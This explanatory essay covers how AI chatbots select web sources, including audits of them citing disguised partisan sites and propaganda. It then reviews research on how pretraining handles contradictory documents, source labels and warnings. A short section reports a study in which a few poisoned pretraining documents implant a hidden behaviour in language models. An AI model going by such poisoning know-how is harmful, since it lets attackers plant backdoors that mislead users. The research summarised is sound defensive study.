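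For the chatbots, SourceBench records only the pages cited in the final answer, so it can't separate poor search results from poor selection. Jin and colleagues came closer to separating them in a smaller experiment that connected two versions of DeepSeek 3.2, one with reasoning and one without, to Tavily and to Gensee. The overall scores they report don't match their formula, so the overall scores in this table come from applying the formula to their scores for each criterion.

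| | With Tavily | With Gensee |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2, no reasoning | 79.0 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, reasoning | 85.6 | 83.4 |

Without reasoning, the model cited better pages when it used the better search tool. Adding reasoning to the weaker tool improved the citations about as much. In one shopping example, the reasoning model identified that Tavily's results didn't reflect some of the user's requirements and searched again. Jin and colleagues conclude that a good search tool can outperform reasoning, but the scores of 85.4 and 85.6 are effectively tied. Using reasoning with the better tool brought no further gain.

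They also argue that AI search finds good evidence that ordinary search ranks low, because GPT-5's sources overlapped least with Google's first five pages of results. But only 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's sources appeared in those results, and it scored slightly below Google, so looking beyond Google isn't enough.

### Pages made for chatbots to find

SourceBench measures general page quality, but some publishers now design pages to influence chatbots. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes a network of 37 political websites, ten of which posed as local news outlets. All but one of the 37 were registered within eight minutes on 15 September 2026. The sites explicitly allowed AI companies' programs to copy their text, and many of their articles used a question-and-answer format, which chatbots tend to cite.

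In October 2026, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. At the top of its answer, ChatGPT said that the Democrat Sean McCann had the most detailed published plan, and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. All 16 stories on that site were about McCann.

In this case, ChatGPT failed both at finding sources and at choosing which to rely on. Its search returned a weeks-old site with no disclosed owner, whereas Google's first page of results contained none of the network's sites for any of NPR's 37 questions. ChatGPT then used the site to compare the candidates, although the site had published stories about only one of them. McCann's plan may have been the most detailed, but a campaign could also get its candidate's plan described that way by having someone publish more pages about the candidate.

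ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its 37 answers, often alongside better sources such as Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections. Gemini never cited the network, but declined to answer seven questions. NPR asked each question only once, so the counts could change on another day. When NPR asked about five city council candidates whom the network had covered, ChatGPT cited it every time. Researchers call a subject with little credible coverage a data void. Even a system that judges sources well may find no good page on such a subject.

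NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how often seven chatbots cite partisan websites that resemble independent local news. *Politico* published its analysts' account of the audit on 25 September 2026. Gemini cited such sites in 41.7% of its answers, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). ChatGPT had the highest rate, 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, 29.2%. The overall rate was 48.2% (81 of 168 answers).

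According to UDN's *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增* (2026), NewsGuard based its questions on topics that 12 partisan sites had recently covered. The 48.2% is therefore not the rate for election questions in general. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, too few to separate the chatbots in the middle of the ranking. The audit doesn't show whether the search step found better sources or whether the cited articles were false. Its most useful result is that only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan.

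In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six repeated the invented claim as fact, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* (2025). The claim came from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites. Copilot stopped quoting the network's websites directly in March 2025 but then began to use its social media posts, so blocking a publisher's websites may not keep its content out of a chatbot's answers.

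Chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of NewsGuard's test questions, up from 18% a year earlier. But the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero after they gained live web search. If all their other answers correctly rebutted the false claims, the share of questions they answered correctly also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions they did answer, the error rate rose from 26% to 35%.

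### Chatbots against ordinary search

For most users, the alternative to a chatbot is a page of search results, which can also contain propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search results, using 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude a neutral question and a leading question about each story. All six had web access. NPR does not give the model versions.

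The chatbots rejected the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely than search results to leave a false story unchallenged. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, which is a lenient standard because a user might still click on a link that repeated it. The AI summaries that some search engines place above their results did worse than the links. Google's summaries rejected most of the false stories, but Bing's failed to reject most of them.

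This experiment measures whether the answer was right, but NPR also checked the citations. Most AI tools cited state-controlled or state-aligned media about as often as search engines did. Claude cited such sources more often in failed answers than in successful ones, which suggests that poor sources may have contributed to its errors. Meta AI misidentified a fake video as a report by the French magazine *Le Point* and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph. Similarly, models in the workplace chats identified a flaw and still used the figure.

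Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. The first point limits how far the failure rates apply to everyday searches, but it doesn't explain the failures. Microsoft said its AI answers were based on search results and that it encouraged users to check the sources. That advice is less helpful when the source is a page disguised as local news. The failed questions NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary, which removes those errors but may not prevent similar ones.

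### Who decides what counts as reliable

In its reply to NPR, OpenAI pointed to its published rules for model behaviour, under which its assistant should use evidence from reliable sources. People disagree about which sources are reliable. Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots are being weaponized with left-wing media bias* reports that the right-leaning Media Research Center accuses chatbots of relying on left-wing media. In one of the article's examples, Gemini answered a question about a Democratic Senate candidate by citing a favourable CNN video and left out a critical Fox News report. Readers may therefore disagree about whether a model that favours established news organisations is careful or biased.

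The auditors also have interests. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. In the EBU study, public broadcasters judged how assistants used the broadcasters' own journalism, which they want AI companies to feature more prominently. These interests are a reason to prefer results that others can check, though they don't make the findings wrong.

Product rankings also depend on how quality is defined. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues measured the credibility of sources separately from whether those sources supported the answer. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation, and Perplexity had the most credible sources. In SourceBench, Perplexity Sonar Pro ranked tenth, far behind GPT-5. The two studies used different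 questions and possibly different versions of Perplexity, so both results may be correct.

Even if everyone accepted a rating system, it would not show which page has the better evidence. SourceBench gives its top accuracy score to claims backed by primary sources such as governments, universities and scientific work, and both statin pages could meet that standard.

Without relying on anyone's rating of a source, people can check whether a page exists, whether it supports a claim, and sometimes who paid for it. NewsGuard found left-leaning sites in 36.3% of chatbot answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The left-leaning networks had also published much more often during the period, so the gap doesn't necessarily show political bias in the chatbots.

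A chatbot can report where a figure comes from without deciding which publishers deserve trust. In the July 2026 test, someone asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. It replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data.

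## What training does with contradictory documents

A website disguised as local news can mislead a chatbot that finds it in a search. It can also end up in the text that developers use for pretraining, alongside pages that contradict it. During pretraining, the model learns to predict both without having to judge which is right, and usually nothing in the data marks the correct one.

### Copying frequencies

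A model's loss is lowest when the probability it gives a claim equals the share of documents that contain the claim, as in the example of the three drug authors. Reproducing these shares is called frequency matching.

A model predicts text from context, so its predictions depend on the kind of document. Suppose 70% of forum posts about statins and memory say that the drugs cause memory loss, but only 10% of medical reviews do. A perfect predictor would give the claim a probability of 70% after an opening that reads like a forum post and 10% after one that reads like a review. Both figures correctly predict what such writers say, but neither is the probability that statins cause memory loss. A new trial that settled the question would not change the figures until people wrote about it.

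The most frequent claim is often true. For example, most documents that name Spain's capital give it as Madrid. But the most frequent claim is false when a popular mistake appears more often than its corrections. Frequency also only loosely predicts what real models learn. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks facts through pretraining, reports that models learned some facts that had appeared ten times or fewer in training and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times.

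### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

A real model might do better than one that only copies answers as often as they appear in its training data, if correct answers are easier to learn. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The models had no post-training, so the results bear directly on the claim about the training objective.

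One problem is to simplify $3(2x+5)-4x$, which equals $2x+15$. In the random-error version of the corpus, a step goes wrong unpredictably, and the answer might be $2x+11$. In the coherent version, the wrong solutions apply the same false rule every time, such as $a(b+c)=ab+c$, which would give $2x+5$.

The obvious test is to compare the probability a model gives to the right solution with the probability it gives to a wrong one. With random errors, the largest of the main models, at 86 million parameters, favoured the right solution in 87.4% of these pairs. This does not establish a preference for truth, because a model that only copies frequencies could score even higher. If half the solutions are right and the other half are spread evenly over $N$ possible errors, such a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one $0.5/N$. With ten possible errors, each wrong answer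 has a probability of 0.05, so the model favours the right answer in every pair.

Krestnikov therefore compares the right answer with all the errors that the program could have produced:

$$\text{share}=\frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{right})+\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many errors there are. The table also includes a second corpus, in which each problem appears with either a right or a wrong solution, but not both.

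| Parameters | Main corpus, random errors: pairs won by the right answer | Main corpus, random errors: share | Second corpus, random errors: share | Second corpus, one false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

At 86 million parameters, the right answer's share is nine points higher than it would be if the model only reproduced how often each answer appears in training. The smaller models don't favor the right answer on the main corpus, but those with at least 12 million parameters do on the second corpus.

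A model that can't do the algebra spreads its probability over many answers, most of them wrong, so the very low shares don't mean that small models prefer errors. In a related test with no wrong solutions in the training text, the 3.5-million-parameter model gave the right answer only 64% of the probability, compared with 99.7% for the largest model. The small models could therefore have a small preference for truth that their scores don't show.

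The nine-point preference for the right answer comes from how the model learns, not from the training objective. Half the solutions in the corpus are wrong, so the model would predict the text slightly better if it gave the right answer a 50% share.

The paper's title refers to a possible explanation, compression. A few rules of algebra cover every correct solution, while a model has to memorise random errors one by one, so the correct solutions take up less of its capacity. The current version of the paper withdraws three claims made in the first: that the preference for truth grew as the false system became more complicated, that it appeared in models of every size, and that consistent errors scored below chance. For example, when the number of competing false rules rose from two to ten, the right answer won 90% of pairs, up from 79%, but its share fell from 48% to 39%. Krestnikov now treats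 compression as the motivation for the work, not as a mechanism that the experiments measured.

### Errors that agree with one another

When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the models in the main experiments did not favor the correct solutions at any model size. On the main corpus, the correct solution's share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, which makes them a little easier to predict. Length may not explain the whole shortfall, because the share was still only 46.7% to 49.3% when both solutions were the same length.

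If the false rule is more common than the true one, the models follow it. The smallest models favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions used the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Results on Wikipedia text were similar to those for the even split. When half the paragraphs had their names and places replaced according to one consistent scheme, models favoured the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

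The one exception came from a separate series of experiments with false rules of increasing complexity. The correct answer beat the simplest false rule at every model size, with a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. That rule was also consistent, so consistency alone doesn't determine whether a falsehood survives, and Krestnikov leaves open what does.

Another experiment tested models with up to 3.08 billion parameters and varied how predictable the errors were. In one version, a wrong answer was the correct product of two numbers plus one of ten fixed amounts, determined by the last digit of a number in the problem. A model can learn to predict these errors, even though they look varied. This table shows the right answer's share on new problems. A model that only copied the frequency of answers in its training data would score between 50% and 51.3%.

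| How the training text chose its wrong answers | 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| By a digit in the problem | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| No wrong answers | 97.9% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

Making the errors predictable was enough to remove the right answer's advantage. The models scored about 44%, but they may have become less sure of the right answer without coming to prefer the false system. When Krestnikov compared the right answer only with the wrong answer that the digit rule gave, the right answer's share was 65% in a model with 474 million parameters. Together, the two figures imply that about a third of the probability went to other wrong answers, which the rule would never have produced for that problem.

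Scattered errors affect users less than one would expect from these shares. If software always picks the most likely continuation, even a frequency copier will tend to give the right answer, because no single error is as common. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their own solutions, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent false rule. Typing mistakes and misremembered dates are mostly scattered errors, but a popular myth about a drug is a consistent one, and repetition can make it the most likely answer.

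These results come from a single-author preprint and are mostly based on artificial mathematics. The billion-parameter models were trained only twice in most conditions and saw less than half of their training text. An older design with 413 million parameters barely showed the preference against random errors, so the effect may depend on the type of model as well as its size. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

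### Guessing what kind of author is writing

In Krestnikov's corpora, only the mathematics distinguishes a right solution from a wrong one. Real documents contain more clues, and a model that uses them can do better than copy the overall frequency. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to recognise kinds of author. Authors who tend to be truthful may share features such as a formal style. A model that groups these authors together can infer from a text's opening that its author is the truthful kind, and predict true statements even on subjects where it has never seen that author before.

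This fits frequency matching. The model still predicts what writers of a given kind would say, but some kinds of writer are usually right.

To test the idea, Joshi and colleagues used Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a misconception. A probe could predict better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be true, using only the model's processing of the question. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of true answers, as marked by another model, rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

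A simpler possible explanation is that the model partly learned to reject what it is asked. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is well within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%. The evidence that truthfulness carries over to new material is therefore weaker than the evidence that untruthfulness does.

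Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on equations by artificial authors. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, and for each operator, an author tended to use one or the other. In one version, some authors were truthful about every operator. The models predicted that a new author who had been truthful about three operators would be truthful about the fourth. In the other version, each author was truthful about different operators, so there was no generally truthful group. The models predicted that even the most truthful new author would be wrong about the fourth operator, because the most similar author in the training text was wrong about it.

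So prediction can teach a model to generalise truthfulness, but only if reliable authors have something in common. Each equation in this experiment began with a symbol for its author, whereas a model trained on the web has to infer the author from the text unless developers add source labels. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features real models use, or whether those features are related to truth. If formal style is one of them, a model will be more likely to treat a false claim as true when the claim is written like a news report.

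### The advantage of a formal style

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that style affects which claims a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of biographies for them, each in a different style. Olivia Hamilton, for example, was born in Nanjing in 2012 according to a newspaper-style text and in Paris in 1803 according to one written like a novel. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both versions, then checked which version of each fact the model gave a higher probability.

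| Styles compared | How often the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference is modest and depends heavily on the type of fact. The model favoured the newspaper over social media for 77.6% of birth dates, but for an average of only 56.5% of the other facts. The preference also depends on how the test is worded. When Li and colleagues wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the newspaper's overall advantage over the novel stayed about the same, but its score fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for university subjects.

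In another family of models, Pythia, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. Li and colleagues think that models learn during pretraining which styles tend to agree with other documents, and then give more weight to new claims in those styles. To test this, they added neutral biographies that supported one side or the other for some of the people, and measured the model's preference for the remaining people. The preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when the extra biographies supported both sides equally, and reversed when nine in ten supported the novels.

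A model that learns this way has a rudimentary sense of source quality, based on how often a source has agreed with others. Agreement is useful evidence if the other documents are independent and mostly right. But a style that usually agreed with a popular mistake would gain influence in the same way. The reversal also shows that the preference isn't tied to anything that makes journalism reliable, such as checking facts. Li and colleagues observed all this during fine-tuning on invented facts, so it is still a hypothesis that the preference arises the same way in pretraining.

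### Directions that track truth

Even if a model's answers reflect what people write, it might still separate true statements from false ones internally. Researchers look for this with probes. If $h$ is the list of numbers inside the model after it reads a statement, a linear probe estimates the probability that the statement is true as

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The list of weights $w$ is called a truth direction, because statements whose internal numbers lie further along it get a higher probability of being true. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that sufficiently large models represent truth in this linear way.

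Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how prediction alone could produce such a direction. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Their artificial texts each contain two facts, such as France's capital and Churchill's nationality. In a share $\rho$ of the texts both facts are right, and in the rest both are random. A model that notices an error in the first fact can stop expecting the second to be right. If there are many possible wrong answers, this lowers its loss on the second fact by

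$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is a full bit when half the texts are true, and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

When 99% of the texts were true, the models memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and a truth direction appeared after about 7,500 steps. With 99.9% true texts, the direction also appeared, but later. It never appeared in these models when every text was true.

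"True" here means only that an answer is the usual one for its subject in the training text. If most documents repeated a myth, the same process would class the myth as true. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also weak. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled "certainly false" appeared together in news articles about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a "false" event may come from an accurate report that it did not happen.

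A model that can tell true from false doesn't necessarily tell the truth. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama 3 8B complete a factual statement that followed either true or false sentences. The correct completion was about four and a half times as likely after two true sentences as after two false ones. Frequency matching predicts this, because a writer who has just made two false claims is more likely to make a third. When the researchers shifted the model's activations along the truth direction, the correct completion generally became more likely, even after false sentences. The direction therefore affects the output, but it usually keeps the model consistent with the text it is continuing.

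These directions may also not be general. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes classified true statements containing "not" as false and false ones as true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Probes were less reliable when checking a statement required counting or several steps of arithmetic, and telling the model to assess correctness changed the direction. The paper tested only instruction-tuned models, so its results don't show what pretraining alone produces. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds that, in small models, a single direction captures less of the available signal when the model lacks the facts, which is when a user would most need it.

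### A small number of corrupted documents

A few documents planted as deliberate sabotage can do harm even in an enormous collection, which frequency matching might seem to rule out. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of corrupted documents needed to implant a hidden behaviour stayed nearly the same, although the largest training set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest.

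Souly and colleagues studied hidden behaviours, not false beliefs, so their result doesn't show how many documents it takes to instil a false belief in a model. But it is compatible with frequency matching, because a model's predictions depend on how often something appears in a particular context, not in the training data as a whole. If few people write about a subject, a handful of documents may make up most of the training data on it.

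## What training does with source labels and warnings

Developers usually know which website a page came from, and sometimes know that a page is false. To help a model judge which documents to trust, they can start the page with a source label, such as the site's address, or a warning that the text is untrue. Source labels can make pretraining more efficient, and in small experiments models have absorbed more from a source whose earlier statements proved reliable. Warnings have worked much less well, even when they were long, explicit and repeated.

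### A tag on the useful text

Early evidence that labels help came from invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on short texts giving each person's birth date, university, employer and other details, and calculated how many bits of this information each model had stored. They then added "junk" biographies of 100 million other people, which made up seven-eighths of the training text and rarely covered the same person more than once or twice. Each of the original people still appeared 100 times, but the models' capacity for storing facts about them fell by up to a factor of 20.

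Starting every useful biography with the same special token cut that loss to a factor of two. With the token and 300 readings instead of 100, the loss disappeared. Nobody told the models what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that web addresses could have the same effect, and that a model could learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge.

However, the junk in this experiment was as accurate about its people as the useful biographies were about theirs. Its facts rarely recurred, so storing them didn't help a model predict later text. When the junk repeatedly covered the same 1,000 people, it did no harm, even without a token. The token therefore marked text whose facts would recur. By that standard, a website that repeated one health myth in thousands of articles would also qualify for the token.

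### Web addresses in pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested source labels on real web pages. During the first 90% of pretraining, they put the website's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The loss counted only the document's own tokens, so the model could use the domain name but wasn't trained to predict it. They left the domain names out of the last 10% because a model that saw them throughout training averaged only 50.3% on ten standard tests when they were missing, compared with 55.7% after ordinary pretraining.

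With the final phase included, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens. A model trained without the addresses needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third.

A model that learns faster does not necessarily judge sources better. When Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7%. The model therefore didn't need to recognise the name "Wikipedia", though it could still have learned from a site's pages how good the site was. But short topic labels, such as "technology leader biography", worked about as well as addresses, with an average of 56.6%. These labels reveal little about who wrote a page, so there is less need to assume that the model learned how good each site was. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise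 useful sources, or may just organise what it reads better, without judging its quality.

The model did learn that sites differ. Without worked examples in the prompt, it answered 54.7% of common-sense questions correctly. Putting the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, before the questions raised this to 60.9%, while using 4chan's address instead lowered it to 53.6%. Frequency matching predicts this kind of difference, because the address is a clue to what kind of person wrote the text that follows. Some of the gain may also come from format, because a trivia site contains many questions followed by short, correct answers.

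*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared two kinds of label on a collection of educational web pages: full web addresses and quality scores of 3, 4 or 5. A model trained with the addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but the quality scores gave no improvement. If models use labels to judge sources, the scores should have been more useful than the addresses, because they state a document's quality directly.

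The same score did help when Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, used a version with at least ten times as many steps. The saving was about the same as with addresses, and using both labels brought no lasting extra benefit. These results suggest that a label helps by sorting documents finely, whatever it sorts them by. The score is a classifier's estimate of how educational a page is, and the classifier was trained on another model's ratings. A page can be educational in style and still wrong.

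Fan, Hashemi and colleagues also put labels after the documents and trained the model to predict them. This is closer to judging a source, because the model has to work out the label from the text. The coarse score now helped a little; the model matched the ordinary one after 80 billion tokens.

### When labels make a model worse

In the earlier study by Fan and colleagues, the benefit of training with addresses depended on the prompt. With five worked examples before each question, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% and the ordinary model 46.7%. Without examples, they scored almost the same, at 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, using different data and a different testing program.

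Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training*, offer an explanation for the role of the prompt. When a question arrives without a label, a model has to combine what each possible source $s$ would say:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_s P(s\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt},s)$$

Training with labels gives the model good practice at predicting what a given source says, but less practice at working out the source from the text, because the label already supplies it.

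In the earlier invented example, 70% of forum posts and 10% of medical reviews say that statins cause memory loss. If a prompt fits both kinds of text equally well, the right prediction for that claim is 40%. A model that has learned both figures but assigns a 90% probability to the text being a forum post would predict 64%.

Higuchi and colleagues tested this with artificial languages. Each text followed one of 32 grammars, defined by five either-or choices. Half of the training texts began with labels giving some or all of those choices, and the rest had blanks instead. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled text and recorded how often it continued the text grammatically.

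| Tokens given | No labels in training | Three choices labelled | All five labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

After five tokens, probes found almost no information about the grammar inside the models trained with three or five labels. By 50 tokens, those models had mostly caught up. All the models had the same average loss on unlabelled text, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the problem.

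The risk for source-quality judgement is that a model trained with source labels gets worse at recognising a source from a few words. However, real prompts may contain more clues than five symbols of an artificial language. In Fan and colleagues' tests on real text, training with web addresses neither improved nor visibly harmed performance on short prompts.

Developers already use such labels in large models. The AI company StepFun reports in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) that it put the content type, language, domain and source before each pretraining example. The resulting model has 196 billion parameters and trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Its base version scored 31.6% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and beat a DeepSeek base model about three times its size. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show whether the labels improved the score.

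### Learning to trust a tag

In these pretraining experiments, an unreliable source did not have to contradict the other training data. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) included one that did in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They point out that "useful" text in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment was text about subjects that came up often, whereas in their own it was text that agreed with the rest of the data.

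Researchers fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage used definitions of made-up aliases, such as a line stating that "xyz" means Cleopatra, together with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as the reliable and unreliable tags. Definitions with the reliable tag matched the answers, so "xyz" was described as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag did not, so an alias defined as Socrates might be described as someone who lived in the UK.

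In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions or answers. It then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the model could only have learned the difference between them in the first stage. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

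The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but the two kinds differed in how much learning them also changed its answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this by comparing the adjustments that training would make to the weights for a definition and for the matching answers. These adjustments pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag, so learning one helped with the other. The researchers don't know what causes this alignment.

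The effect was small. The model must have absorbed some of the unreliable source's definitions, because in the first stage contradicted definitions made its answers slightly worse than having no definition. When asked directly for the name behind a new alias, it did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages.

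A source's learned reputation can also outweigh the evidence. When the tags predicted reliability 95% of the time, how well the model absorbed a definition depended more on its tag than on whether it matched the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to trust a popular conspiracy theory in the same way if enough other text appears to support it.

### Warnings that barely reduce belief

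A warning in plain English should be easier for a model to use than a random tag, which acquires meaning only through training. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Negation Neglect*. They invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document, stating that the story was false and that readers shouldn't believe it.

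Researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, for each claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions of four types, some designed to catch a model that repeats a claim without relying on it elsewhere. Training on documents with warnings raised average belief in the claims from 2.5% to 88.6%. Training on the same documents without warnings raised it to 92.4%, a difference of only 3.8 percentage points. Adding reminders before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help much either.

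The model could understand the warnings. When Mayne and colleagues put the same documents in its context instead of training on them, it accepted the claims only 15.3% of the time. After training, GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model also accepted claims that their training documents labelled false.

Other kinds of label failed too. When documents described the claim as fiction or gave it a 3% chance of being true, the smaller Qwen model's belief in it still rose from 12.0% to more than 97% in every case. The problem also affected behaviour. Qwen3-30B was trained on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each with a warning that a model should not respond like this. It picked up the bad behaviour about as often as it did when trained without the warnings, though not every model did.

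Mayne and colleagues found two changes that worked better. Adding what really happened, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, reduced belief to 39.9%, though the most plausible false claims were the hardest to correct. Rewriting the false statements in the documents as denials, such as "Ed Sheeran did not win", reduced belief to 0% for one claim and 7% for another.

The 7% belief rate was for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, is a dentist. After training on repeated statements that he is not a dentist, the model denied that he was one in open answers but still filled a blank with "dentist". Belief fell to 1.6% when the researchers stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry. The repeated denials had apparently linked his name with the job.

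The models learned very different things from "Ed Sheeran did not win" and "The following story is false", although both are denials. This weakens one possible defence of the models, which is that a denial can be evidence for the claim it denies. For example, a reader might reasonably become more suspicious if a government suddenly insisted that a minister had not taken a bribe.

### Two beliefs that fit the same text

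The training loss doesn't determine which belief the model ends up with. Mayne and colleagues showed this with the false claim that Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained the smaller Qwen model on the documents with warnings, together with 150 open-ended questions whose answers denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to deny the claim and still predicted new documents of the same kind just as well as a model trained without the questions. The loss fell from 2.00 to 1.12 for both models.

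Mayne and colleagues then removed the questions and continued training on the documents. Belief in the eruption rose quickly. A model that follows the warnings can therefore predict the documents just as well as one that doesn't, but further training moves it towards belief. They attribute this to an inductive bias, a tendency of training to favour one of several solutions that fit the data. They leave open where the bias comes from.

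Part of the answer may be that a warning at the top of a document doesn't reveal the claim that follows. Storing a link between Sheeran and the medal still helps the model predict that he won gold. In an informal follow-up experiment consistent with this idea, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the context before each document, but didn't train the model to predict that paragraph. Belief in the claim did not rise at all. The model could copy the details from the added paragraph, so storing them was less useful.

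### Why models don't think Harry Potter is real

The web contains a great deal of fiction, satire and outdated news, so if training generally ignored labels, pretraining should leave models with many false beliefs. Yet models correctly identify Harry Potter as a character in a book. Critics of the result have therefore suggested that training ignores labels only during fine-tuning.

In reply, the researchers note that many pages describe Harry Potter as a book or film series, so a model doesn't have to rely on a warning attached to the story. They also recall an unpublished test in which half the documents supported a false claim and half denied it within the sentence. The model's belief in the most outlandish claims ended up near zero. Post-training may also help models separate fact from fiction.

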